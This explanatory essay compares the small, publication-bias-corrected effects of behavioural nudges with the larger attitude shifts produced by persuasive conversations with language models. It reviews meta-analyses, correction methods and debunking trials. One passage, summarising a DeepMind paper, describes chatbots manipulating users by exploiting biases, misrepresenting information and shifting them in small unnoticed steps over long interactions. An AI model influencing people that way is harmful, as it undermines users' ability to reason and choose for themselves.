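# Small nudge effects, strong AI persuasion and the ethics of influence

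## What is a nudge, and how is influence measured?

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without forbidding any option or significantly changing incentives, and that people can easily avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word this sense in their book *Nudge* (2008), and governments adopted the idea, partly because nudges usually cost little. Sunstein reported in *Nudging* (2014) that Britain had a Behavioural Insights Team, sometimes called the Nudge Unit, and that the White House had a similar team. Meanwhile, philosophers and lawyers argued over when an institution may nudge people, a debate that can be called nudge ethics.

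More recently, researchers have used similar experiments to measure how well language models, the programs behind chatbots, can persuade people. A model argues for a position in conversation, and the experimenter records how far the other person's opinion moves. The average nudge looks weak once we account for unpublished failures, whereas a single conversation with a language model can shift attitudes by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. We need to know what a nudge is and what these numbers measure before we can tell whether the two findings are comparable and whether an ethics written for nudges applies to chatbots.

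### The definition, condition by condition

The definition of a nudge starts from choice architecture, the setting in which people choose. This setting includes the order of the options, their wording, and the default, which is what happens if someone does nothing. Thaler and Sunstein call anyone who arranges it a choice architect. Their examples include the manager of a cafeteria, the designer of a ballot paper, and a doctor who describes alternative treatments to a patient. Options must be presented in some order, so some choice architecture is always in place.

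To be a nudge, a feature of that setting must change behaviour predictably, and in a way that Thaler and Sunstein say would not affect a perfectly rational chooser (an "Econ", in their vocabulary). An Econ who wants cake takes it wherever it is placed, whereas human beings are more likely to take what they see first. Thaler and Sunstein allow for unintentional nudges. For example, an employer who pays staff every two weeks rather than monthly may unintentionally lead them to save more. The philosopher Helena Siipi, in *Danger of Slippery Slopes in Nudge Research* (2024), follows several other scholars in reserving the word for deliberate arrangements.

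A nudge must also leave every option open to the chooser. This separates nudges from bans and mandates, and is why their defenders say they preserve freedom.

A nudge also must not significantly change economic incentives. Siipi notes that many scholars read this condition more broadly, so that it also rules out arrangements that demand a lot of time or trouble or impose substantial social or psychological penalties. Thaler and Sunstein concede in a footnote that hiding the sweets in an obscure corner makes them take more effort to reach, and they count such an arrangement as a nudge only if the extra effort is small.

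Finally, the intervention must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Siipi takes this to mean that, in practice, someone who doesn't want what the nudge promotes can easily resist it. For example, a customer who came for a salami pizza can walk past the salad and order the pizza.

Pension enrolment is the standard example of a default. Many American employers used to require new staff to fill in a form to join the company savings plan; under automatic enrolment, staff are in the plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, cite research by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent after such a switch. The switch need not change the plan itself, and opting out takes little effort. Most employees at firms that match contributions join eventually under either system, so part of the default's effect is to make them join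 sooner.

A text message about tomorrow's doctor's appointment is a nudge too. It adds no reward or penalty, and when it works, it's because people forget and put things off. Sunstein stresses that the recipient should be able to act on the message at once. His other examples include messages about what most people do, such as "nine out of ten hotel guests reuse their towels". He reports that these tend to be most powerful when they are local and specific, for instance when they describe taxpayers in the reader's own community rather than taxpayers in general.

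A tax on sweets is not a nudge, because it works by raising the price, and an Econ would respond to a higher price too. The tax may still be good policy, and it may well reduce consumption while leaving every sweet on the shelf. In the final edition of their book, Thaler and Sunstein (2021) added a sentence to the definition that explicitly excludes taxes, fines and subsidies.

Nudging is a technique, and people can use it for any purpose. A supermarket that puts chocolate beside the till to sell more of it is using the same tool as the school with its fruit. Libertarian paternalism is a doctrine about purposes. It holds that institutions, public or private, may steer people towards what is good for them by their own judgement, provided they stay free to choose otherwise. It is libertarian because people can opt out, and paternalist because it aims to make them better off. The standard for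 "better off" has shifted somewhat. In the 2003 essay Thaler and Sunstein intended to measure it as objectively as possible; in the book the test became the choosers' own judgement, and the final edition describes a paternalism "of means, not of ends". That judgement is closer to what people would choose with full attention, complete information and complete self-control than to whatever they happen to choose, so the choice architect has to guess much of it.

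### Presentation and belief

Moving the fruit to eye level can lead a pupil to take it more often without changing what the pupil believes about fruit or how much they like it. Persuasion, in the ordinary sense, works by changing beliefs. Someone offers a reason, or something that passes for one, and the listener comes to think differently. The listener may then act differently in many settings, including ones the persuader never arranged.

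The word "nudge" covers some influences that work through the arrangement of options, some that work through belief, and some that do both. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, distinguishes nudges that inform people, nudges that make a choice easier, and nudges that rely on inertia and procrastination. A calorie label informs people, as does the notice about hotel towels, which gives the guest a fact. Elsewhere Sunstein counts a plain recommendation as a nudge. A default can also work through belief, since people often take it as a hint about what the institution recommends. The word "nudge" fits less well when the whole intervention is a sustained argument.

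A chatbot can work in both ways through the same stream of text. Suppose someone asks one for help choosing a pension fund. The reply names three funds out of hundreds, puts one at the top, and perhaps offers to fill in the form for that one. All of this is choice architecture, and the chatbot is in the same position as the doctor with the alternative treatments. But the user can then ask why the top fund is better, and the chatbot will give reasons and, unlike a cafeteria counter or a leaflet, respond to the user's objections with further reasons suited to them.

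*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely by Google DeepMind researchers, identifies this back-and-forth as one reason chatbots pose new kinds of risk. A chatbot can adjust its approach to what the user has just written. It can also influence the user over long interactions, in steps small enough to escape notice, and no human reviews most of these exchanges. The paper defines "persuasion" as any influence on belief or action that a person can resist. It divides this into rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. According to the paper, the division is hard to maintain in practice because one conversation often contains both.

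### Measuring an effect

People may change their opinions or join a pension plan without any prompting, so researchers measure an intervention's effect by randomly dividing people into a treated group and a control group and comparing the two afterwards. The result is relative to what the control group got. In a trial of a nudge, the control group typically faces the old arrangement, which is itself choice architecture; as Sunstein points out, new nudges mostly replace existing ones. In a trial of a chatbot, the control group might have no conversation, have a conversation about something harmless, or read a page of written arguments, and each comparison measures a different effect.

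For outcomes with two possible values, such as joining a plan or not, the simplest measure is the difference between two percentages, in percentage points. The rise in pension enrolment from 49 to 86 percent is 37 percentage points. The same rise can also be described as a relative increase of about 76 percent, which sounds far more impressive.

Because attitudes come in degrees, experimenters often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If the treated group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is eight points. The average would be the same whether everyone in the treated group moved by eight points or a fifth of them moved by forty and the rest stayed put, so an eight-point effect does not mean that eight percent of people changed their minds.

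Studies that use different scales need a common unit, and the usual one is the standardised effect size, *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of treated group} - \text{mean of control group}}{\text{standard deviation of the outcome}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. With means of 58 and 50 and a standard deviation of 25, *d* is 8/25, or 0.32. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who popularized *d*, suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough benchmarks for small, medium and large effects, and these labels are still used.

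Standardised effect sizes deserve some caution. If the same eight-point shift occurs among people who disagree less with one another, with a standard deviation of 16, *d* rises to 0.5 even though the intervention moved people just as far. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the handbook for reviewers from the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, warns that standardising assumes differences in spread between studies come from the scales and not from the people.

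The effect of being offered a treatment can differ from the effect of receiving it. Suppose researchers offer a conversation with a chatbot to 1,000 people, and only 600 take it up. Those 600 move by ten points on average and the other 400 not at all. The effect of *assignment* to the treatment is then six points, averaged over all 1,000, while the effect of *receiving* it is ten points for the 600 who did. An analysis by assignment, known as "intention to treat", keeps the random division intact. Shrier, Steele and colleagues (2014) point out in *Beyond intention to treat* that it gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of assignment but a biased estimate of the effect of receipt. Comparing only the 600 with the whole control group doesn't remove the bias, since people who accept such an offer may be more curious, or easier to persuade, than people who decline. If the offer has no effect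 by itself, dividing the six points by the share who took it up (6/0.6) gives the ten-point effect of receipt. The smaller number is often more relevant to a policy, because many people never receive the treatment, for example when they leave a letter unopened, while the larger number measures how strongly a conversation affects a person who has it.

### Combining many studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a weighted average, in which more precise studies, usually the larger ones, count for more. Pooling reduces random error, but it does not correct errors that all the studies share or that arise from how the studies were selected.

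Publication bias occurs when positive or statistically significant results are published more often than null or negative ones. If 200 trials test a nudge that has no effect, about five will show a significant benefit by chance at the conventional five percent threshold, and about five will show a significant harm. If journals publish only the five that show a benefit, a meta-analysis of the published trials will find a convincing effect. Statisticians can try to correct for the missing studies, but they have to make assumptions about them.

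Heterogeneity is real variation in the effect from one intervention or setting to another, beyond what sampling error would produce. If half of all nudges raise the desired behaviour by ten percentage points and half do nothing, the average effect is five points, though no nudge has that effect. Many meta-analyses therefore assume a distribution of true effects instead of a single one. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, recommend presenting this variation with a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting is likely to fall. When the interval is wide, a policymaker learns little from the average about the effect of the next nudge.

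### A mild influence and a strong one

Thaler and Sunstein called libertarian paternalism "relatively weak, soft, and nonintrusive", and in their 2003 essay they described putting fruit before dessert as "fairly mild". They meant that a nudge blocks no choices and burdens nobody much, but they also said that defaults can have "huge effects". In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) argues that critics are mistaken to believe nudges work only at the margins, and cites the more than 11 million poor American children who receive free school meals through automatic enrolment.

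An argument from a chatbot is just as mild by that standard, because it forbids nothing, changes no price, and leaves the user free to close the window. But the salami-pizza test, on which anyone with a contrary preference can easily go their own way, only works if the preference survives the encounter, and a persuasive conversation may change it. An ethics written for influence that its proponents called mild now has to deal with influence that leaves people just as free formally but has large measured effects on them.

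## How large is the average nudge after correction for publication bias?

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) averaged hundreds of experiments and concluded that nudges change behaviour by about *d* = 0.43, a small to medium effect by Cohen's labels. In July 2022 PNAS, which had published the paper, printed three critical replies. In two of them, the estimated average was close to zero after correction for publication bias. Researchers have since disagreed partly about statistical method and partly about whether it is meaningful to average interventions as different as cafeteria layouts, bedtime reminders and pension defaults.

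### Where the 0.43 comes from

Mertens and colleagues looked for randomised experiments that tested only one kind of nudge on individuals, without added financial incentives or education, and measured their choices in real or hypothetical situations. Their first version had 455 effects from 214 publications, with an average of 0.45. *Correction for Mertens et al., The effectiveness of nudging* (PNAS, 2022) reduced this to 447 effects from 212 publications, with an average of 0.43. A blogger who had reported some of the errors checked the revised files in *How effective is nudging? #3* and found about 50 updated effect sizes, most of them minor changes, and a few deletions of results from a retracted study.

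The meta-analysis sorts nudges into three types. *Information* nudges change how options are described, such as a letter comparing a household's energy use with that of its neighbours. *Structure* nudges change how options are arranged, for example through a default. *Assistance* nudges, such as reminders and commitment devices, help people do what they already intend to. Structure nudges had the largest effects in every domain of behaviour, and defaults averaged 0.62 in the first version. Food choices seemed especially easy to influence, with an average effect of 0.65 in the corrected data, compared with 0.24 for financial choices.

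In the first version of their analysis, Mertens and colleagues also reported a 95 percent prediction interval of −0.48 to 1.39 and estimated that about 15 percent of nudges would backfire. So even in that version, the average of 0.43 was a poor predictor of what any particular nudge would do.

Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. If journals published every trial, small and large studies of similar nudges should show about the same average effect, with the small ones scattered more widely around it. Here the small studies report larger effects. The slope in the corrected data is 2.10, so each extra 0.1 of standard error (the typical size of a study's random error) goes with an extra 0.21 of effect. They tested how much this might matter by assuming particular degrees of bias. Assuming moderate bias lowered the average to 0.31, and assuming severe bias lowered it to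 0.08. They judged that the data only partly supported the severe case and kept the unadjusted average as their headline figure.

In *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to the whole procedure of averaging published estimates. A small, noisy study can reach statistical significance only by producing a large estimate, so if researchers mostly publish significant comparisons, the published estimates will be too large even if everyone is honest. Their average will look precise but will also be too large. Other critics had noticed that the dataset included eleven papers by Brian Wansink, a food researcher who left Cornell after a misconduct inquiry, and one by Dan Ariely. Gelman agreed that these should go but thought removing them would change little, and his complaint was about the other 200 or so. (Mertens and colleagues had already reported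 that their results held without the unretracted papers from Wansink's laboratory.) Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician whom Gelman quotes, added that nobody would accept an observational study that put its unadjusted estimate in the abstract, and saw no reason to treat meta-analyses differently.

### How a selection model infers missing studies

Nobody can count the unpublished studies, but under certain assumptions we can estimate their number from the published ones. Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials of nudges whose true effect is always 0.2, and each trial has a standard error of 0.2. An estimate has to exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant, and about 169 of the trials will do so by chance. If journals publish all of those and one in five of the other 831, readers will find 169 significant results and 166 others. The average published effect will be 0.32, compared with a true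 effect of 0.2.

A selection model works backwards from the published results to estimate how many are missing. Because random error follows a bell curve, we can use the number of results just above the significance threshold to estimate roughly how many to expect just below it. If journals contain only a fifth of that number, the model estimates that a non-significant result is a fifth as likely to be published as a significant one, and it gives each published non-significant result five times the weight. The corrected average then falls back towards 0.2.

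In real data the true effects also differ from one another, so the model has to estimate more things at once. Call the average true effect μ, the standard deviation of the true effects τ, and a study's reported effect and standard error *d* and *s*. The function *w* gives the relative chance of publication for a result with a given *p*-value. The probability density of seeing a published result *d* is then

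$$f(d) = \frac{w(p_d)\; N(d \mid \mu,\ \tau^2+s^2)}{\int w(p_x)\; N(x \mid \mu,\ \tau^2+s^2)\,dx}$$

where *N* is the normal (bell-shaped) density. The numerator multiplies how likely the result was to occur by how likely it was to be published once it had occurred. The denominator is the overall chance that a study of this size gets published, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The statistician looks for the values of μ, τ and *w* that best fit all the published results together. In their own check, Mertens and colleagues had instead fixed *w* in advance, which is why they had one answer for moderate bias and another for severe bias.

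The formula assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, symmetric around μ. When part of that distribution is missing from the published record, the model fills it in by symmetry.

Another family of corrections uses the slope between effect size and standard error. The "precision-effect test", or PET, fits a straight line through the published results,

$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i$$

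and takes β₀, the predicted effect of a study with no random error at all, as the corrected average. A variant called PEESE uses *s*² in place of *s*. Both attribute the larger effects of small studies to selection. That can be wrong. A small study may have a larger effect because its researchers stood in the canteen and ran the intervention with care, while the large study sent everyone a letter.

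### Averaging over the models

These methods can disagree, so a researcher can influence the result by choosing among them. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) is meant to avoid this choice by combining many models. The models differ in whether they assume that the average effect is exactly zero, whether they allow the true effect to vary between studies, and how they treat publication bias. Some assume there is no publication bias, and the rest represent it with a selection model, PET or PEESE.

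The analyst begins by giving each model a prior probability and each unknown quantity a prior range. By default, for instance, an effect that isn't zero follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The software then calculates how well each model predicted the data, raises the probability of the models that did well, lowers that of the others, and averages the estimates with the new probabilities as weights:

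$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_k P(M_k \mid \text{data})\;\hat{\mu}_k$$

It also reports a Bayes factor, which is how probable the data are under the models with no average effect, divided by how probable they are under the models with one. A factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the average effect is zero, and a factor near 1 means that they are about equally probable either way.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) applied this method to the corrected Mertens data. Because many publications reported several results, they ran the analysis once with every result and once with only the most precise result from each study. The table gives their estimates of *d*. Their uncorrected figures differ slightly from those of Mertens and colleagues because they analysed each group separately.

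| | Uncorrected | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Food | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Health | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Environment | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Finance | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prosocial behaviour | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
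| Other | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The paper's title is easy to misread. For nudges as a whole the Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data barely changed the odds that there is an average effect. Someone who began with even odds would end up thinking it 49 percent likely that the average is zero. The estimate of 0.04 averages over two possibilities, zero if there is no average effect and roughly 0.08 if there is one. The analysis with only the most precise results favoured an effect by about three to one.

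The result is much firmer for information nudges, with a Bayes factor of about 34 in favour of a zero average, or about 11 with only the most precise results. For assistance nudges, the Bayes factor was 8 or 9. The evidence was inconclusive for structure nudges, which include defaults, with an estimate of 0.12 and a credible interval from 0 to 0.43. The correction therefore weakens the evidence for labels, messages and reminders most, and leaves the effect of rearranging the options uncertain.

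Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data. A selection model that estimates *w* gave −0.01. An average of only the studies large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect gave 0.07. "Trim and fill", which adds a mirror image for each extreme result that lacks a counterpart on the other side, gave 0.08. The methods work quite differently, so their similar results are some reassurance that the low figure doesn't depend on one of them. But Szaszi and colleagues put more weight on the variation in effects. They calculated that if bias is severe, 95 percent of effects would lie within 1.00 of 0.08. Some of that spread may come from publication bias.

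The third reply, Bakdash and Marusich's (2022) *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, examined the shape of the data without fitting a correction. It plotted the effects by domain and found that in finance, food, prosocial behaviour and the "other" group, the number of effects drops sharply at zero or just below it, as though the left side of the distribution had been cut off. The right side has a long tail of large and very large effects. Because that tail pulls up the average, 63 percent of all effects lie below the overall average of 0.43, and in health 73 percent lie below the health average. Bakdash and Marusich think the most likely cause of the drop is that unfavourable results went unpublished.

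### Is there such a thing as the effect of nudging?

Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the research-methods blog Data Colada, thought both sides were arguing over a meaningless number. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the studies behind the largest and smallest effects for reminders and for food.

The largest reminder effect, *d* = 1.18, came from a trial in which researchers texted teenagers about their bedtime. The texts had no significant effect on the 46 participants overall, but the 20 non-Hispanic white participants slept longer. Mertens and colleagues asked for the data on the others, received no reply, and included only this subgroup's result from the trial in their meta-analysis. The smallest reminder effect came from Denmark, where 4 of 37 students chose a vegetarian meal when researchers labelled it "dish of the day", compared with 7 of 47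 without the label. The researchers had not assigned individual students at random.

In the food study with the most negative effect, a menu listed its vegetarian dishes in a separate section and fewer people chose them. The researchers had expected this, so it is unclear why the effect was counted as negative. The largest effect, *d* = 3.08, came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta on days when the cafeteria served them 50% more of it. Barbara Rolls, one of the researchers, told the bloggers that the study had nothing to do with nudging.

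Simmons and colleagues argue that anyone forecasting the effect of a new reminder would ask what it was for and who would get it, rather than rely on 0.29, the average effect for reminders. In their view, correcting for publication bias doesn't solve this problem, because the corrected number still averages the effects of dissimilar nudges. They also find some of the corrected results hard to believe. Maier and colleagues' analysis estimated the effect of every financial nudge as exactly zero, which would mean that a default for car insurance has the same effect as reminding borrowers of a promise to repay. Simmons and colleagues add that researchers may not bother to test nudges whose large effects are already obvious, which would bias the average downward.

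In their *Rejoinder*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agreed that nobody should have pooled such different interventions, and said that they had followed Mertens and colleagues in order to test the claim. They also said that with hindsight they would have called the paper "No *Overall* Evidence". But they defended the average as a tool, using the bedtime texts as their example. A single study with 20 participants is noisy, so a sensible forecast should move its result towards the average of similar studies. The standard formula is

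$$\text{forecast} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(d-\mu)$$

For assistance nudges, the estimated average effect after correction is 0.005, and the estimated standard deviation of true effects is 0.117. The study's *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.49, so the forecast includes only about 5 percent of the gap between the corrected average and the study's result, which makes it 0.07 instead of 1.18.

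This seems right, since nobody should expect bedtime texts to have an effect of 1.18. But the formula only helps if we can learn about this study from the others in its group, which Simmons and colleagues deny. The forecast is better when the other studies are more relevant to this one, and "reminders and commitment devices of every kind" is too broad a group to help much.

The *Rejoinder* also reported how much the true effects vary after correction, which the original paper had not. Their standard deviation is 0.32, down from 0.375 before correction, and 21.5 percent of academic nudges have a true effect above 0.3. A policymaker could reasonably be disappointed by these results, but they don't show that nudges don't work.

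### The missing negative half

In September 2026, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack discussed an odd implication of an average of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.32 in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, on his blog Replication Index. If the true effects are normally distributed with that mean and spread, about 45 percent of nudges reduce the behaviour they were meant to promote. Yet 91 percent of the published estimates are positive. The models reconcile these figures by inferring many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired.

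Schimmack offers another explanation. Perhaps nudges rarely backfire, most of them do very little, and a few do a lot. Most true effects would then sit just above zero, with a long tail to the right, and the published record would look much as it does now even with little selection. The cliff that Bakdash and Marusich found fits either explanation. Schimmack argues that we can't tell from the published data which is correct, and that the near-zero average follows from assuming a symmetric, normal spread. This is a serious objection to the selection models. It applies less to PET or to an average of the large studies alone, because their low figures come from the difference between small and large studies, though both can mislead for other reasons.

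He then proposes averaging only the positive true effects that a model implies, instead of all of them. This gives 0.26 for RoBMA and 0.44 for the selection model, and the second figure is almost the same as the original 0.43. He concludes that the corrections never showed that the positive effects were inflated.

But these figures tell us very little, because any normal distribution centred on zero has a positive half, and the average of that half depends only on the spread:

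$$E[\theta \mid \theta > 0] = \tau\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\tau$$

Schimmack gives spreads of about 0.3 for RoBMA and 0.5 for the selection model, so the formula predicts 0.24 and 0.40. These differ slightly from his figures because of rounding and because the centres aren't exactly zero. If half of all nudges raised the desired behaviour by 0.3 and half lowered it by 0.3, the average positive effect would be 0.3, but an official who picked a nudge at random should expect no effect on average. The positive average would be useful to someone who could tell in advance which nudges have positive effects. Perhaps designers often can, but then the true effects aren't symmetric around zero, and that would need separate evidence.

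Schimmack's other analysis is better because it makes no assumption about how the true effects are distributed. It uses z-curve, a method that works from the strength of the evidence in each published result, and he applies it only to the positive results. He estimates that about 6 percent of the significant positive findings are false positives, with an interval from 2 to 25 percent, and that 72 percent would be significant again if someone repeated the study exactly. These estimates are good evidence that the successes in this literature are not mostly flukes. But they cover only nudges that have already succeeded once, and they don't show how many trials failed. Among the positive results, 66 percent are significant, while the method estimates that 46 percent would be if journals published everything. The interval for that estimate runs from 17 to 73 percent, and selection would be severe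 if the true figure were near the low end.

### Trials from an open drawer

Because more modelling of the published studies won't settle this, it helps to look at trials that were collected whether or not they worked. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) uses the records of every trial run by two large nudge units in the United States, which design and test nudges for government agencies. Most of these trials (87 percent) had never been written up as academic papers, so journals had no chance to select among them. After some exclusions, 126 trials of 243 nudges remained, covering more than 23 million people. The nudges were mostly changes to letters, emails and other official messages, such as simpler wording, reminders, comparisons with other people and prompts to make a plan. The main analysis leaves out defaults, which only one trial had tested, to keep the nudges comparable.

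On average, the nudges raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of about 8 percent over the control groups. The average was 8.7 points in a comparison set of 74 nudges from academic journals. In the published 2022 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges.

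The academic figure was probably also too high because some of the underlying results were faulty. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), the Data Colada writers checked the largest effects in the comparison set. The top three all concerned bananas. A researcher dressed as a shop employee had told customers in a Swedish supermarket, among other things, that organic bananas cost no more than other brands, and the organic share of sales rose from 25 to 76 percent. The comparison was with the previous week's sales, so there was no random control group. The fourth largest effect came from a paper by Wansink. In the seventh, the effect of nudges in school canteens was confused with the effect of hiring a professional chef. DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the upper half of the set, removed the faulty results, and got an average of 6.4 points, which is still more than four times the figure for the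 nudge units.

We can roughly convert the 1.4 points to the scale used in the meta-analyses. Since 1.4 points was an 8 percent increase, about 17.5 percent of people in the control groups did what the nudge encouraged. A yes-or-no outcome with that average has a standard deviation of 0.38, so the effect is 0.014/0.38, or *d* ≈ 0.04, the same as Maier and colleagues' corrected average. The match is partly luck, because the two sets contain different nudges, but it makes the corrected figure hard to dismiss as a product of strange assumptions.

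Very large field trials give similar results. In *A 680000 person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to one of 22 text reminders about flu vaccination or to no message. Over three months the reminders raised vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 6.8 percent. Another trial, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, found that reminders raised uptake of COVID-19 boosters within 30 days by 1.05 points. Both forecasters with expertise and members of the public had expected free rides to the vaccination site to help, and they added nothing. By the same rough conversion, the two trials have effects of 0.04 and 0.05. (A different conversion, through odds ratios, gives 0.05 for the flu trial and for the nudge units, and 0.11 for the boosters.)

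These effects are small but real. In the booster trial, the gain of 1.05 percentage points was a 21 percent increase, because the baseline rate was so low. Texts cost very little, so a health service could easily decide that one extra vaccination per hundred messages is worth the money. The effects are also some evidence against a normal curve centred on zero, in which good and bad nudges cancel out, since the average is a little above zero when we can see all the trials.

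### Newer syntheses

Most meta-analyses since 2022 have again found a modest average effect that shrinks or vanishes after correction. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covered 89 studies of messages that tell people about others' health behaviour. It found a small positive effect that disappeared after correction with RoBMA, with moderate evidence that the true average is zero. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a "second-order" meta-analysis, which combines 14 other meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. Its corrected average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These meta-analyses include many of the same studies and can have the same faults, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

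Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that encouraged households and individuals, without paying them, to do things such as save energy or water, recycle and drive less. The uncorrected average effect was a reduction in environmentally harmful behaviour of 0.093. After a RoBMA correction it was 0.000, with a Bayes factor of 63.5 in favour of a zero average.

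The paper's own checks make this result less decisive. Nearly all the weight in the averaging went to PET, which draws a line through small and large studies and attributes the slope to bias. When Hardaker and colleagues left out PET and PEESE and used only selection models, the estimated reduction was 0.064 and the Bayes factor was 0.776, so the data no longer favoured either answer. The strong conclusion therefore depends on treating the larger effects in small studies as bias, though some may reflect more intensive interventions.

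Only 11 of the 144 estimates are in the dataset's separate category for nudges in the narrow sense. Their average fell from 0.352 to 0.169 after correction, with an interval that reaches zero and a Bayes factor that barely favours an effect. The average effects of information and of comparisons with other people, which many authors also call nudges, fell to almost zero. Similarly, in the table from Maier and colleagues, the correction eliminated the average effect of information but did not rule out an effect of structure.

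Hardaker and colleagues also show why very small effects are hard to establish. In the studies with more than 500 people per group, the uncorrected effect was 0.028. A trial needs at least 40,100 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably, and only 8 of the 17 estimates from these larger studies came from samples that big. Studies in this literature could therefore easily miss a true effect of 0.03.

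A large average can also be of little use. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) pooled 37 studies of nudges that encourage clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from treatment. On average, the nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by about four. But the prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.37 to 46.74, so a nudge there could make these conversations much less likely or much more likely. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

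If averages are this uninformative, it would be more useful to know why some nudges work and others don't. The second-order meta-analysis that Stehlík describes found no robust predictors of success. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), however, uses data from 123 randomised trials of light-touch interventions and reports systematic reasons for their different results, including how motivated people already were and whether the nudged behaviour replaced another one. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) likewise cites research in which people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option it favoured.

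The psychologist David Yeager, in comments that Gelman published, draws a distinction that explains much of the spread. Some nudges, such as strong defaults, bear on a single decision that then stays in force, and their effects can be very large. Others have to influence a long series of later choices. A monthly letter about energy use, for example, works only if people remember it when they leave a room with the light on. Yeager puts the effect of such letters at about 0.02 at best, a saving of 2 or 3 percent, and the effect of exercises in which people plan their gym visits or studying at 0.10 to 0.15. Those estimates come from large, careful trials, and he says that none of them reaches even a quarter of 0.45, the average that Mertens and colleagues first published.

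## How far does one conversation with a language model move people?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat by text for about ten minutes with a language model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A control group usually chats with a model about something unrelated. On public policy questions, the persuasive conversation typically moves people about ten points further than the control conversation. The effect was about four points for American voters choosing between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and as much as 17 points for people who believed in a conspiracy theory. These effects were all measured right after the conversation, and much of the change later fades.

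### Conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have held that conspiracy theories meet a psychological need for believers, in which case facts should do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because their evidence was too weak and too general. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked has particular reasons, which a leaflet about misinformation doesn't address.

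Researchers asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory in their own words, along with the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, used this description to argue against the belief over three rounds of messages, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent. The drop relative to the control group was about 17 points in the first of the two experiments and about 12 in the second. More than a quarter of the people who had the debunking conversation ended up unsure of their theory, according to a 2024 Los Angeles Times report, and the average conversation lasted less than eight and a half minutes.

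These numbers depend partly on who takes part. In trials like this, everyone starts by disagreeing with the model and has plenty of room to move. Some would also rate their belief a little lower the second time without hearing any argument, because people who give a high rating once tend to give a less extreme one later. The control group accounts for this, since its ratings should fall in the same way.

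Standardised effect sizes depend on which standard deviation is used. *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up that removes parts of the dialogue to see which ones matter, admitted only people in the upper half of the belief scale. Their ratings were therefore close together before the conversation, with a standard deviation of 15.6 in one group. Afterwards it rose to 24.6, because some people changed their minds and others didn't. A 12-point drop is 0.77 standard deviations by the first figure and 0.49 by the second. The paper divides by the average of the two standard deviations in one experiment and by the initial one alone in the other, so its two sets of results are not on quite the same scale.

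Later trials have found smaller effects than the first one. In the AI Trials Observatory (November 2026), a compilation of such experiments, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials on conspiracy beliefs, which is still large for a few minutes of reading and typing. In one of the later experiments, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and belief in other unsupported ideas by about six. The drop was similar whether the researchers described the model as a machine or as a human expert, and a chattier tone made no measurable difference.

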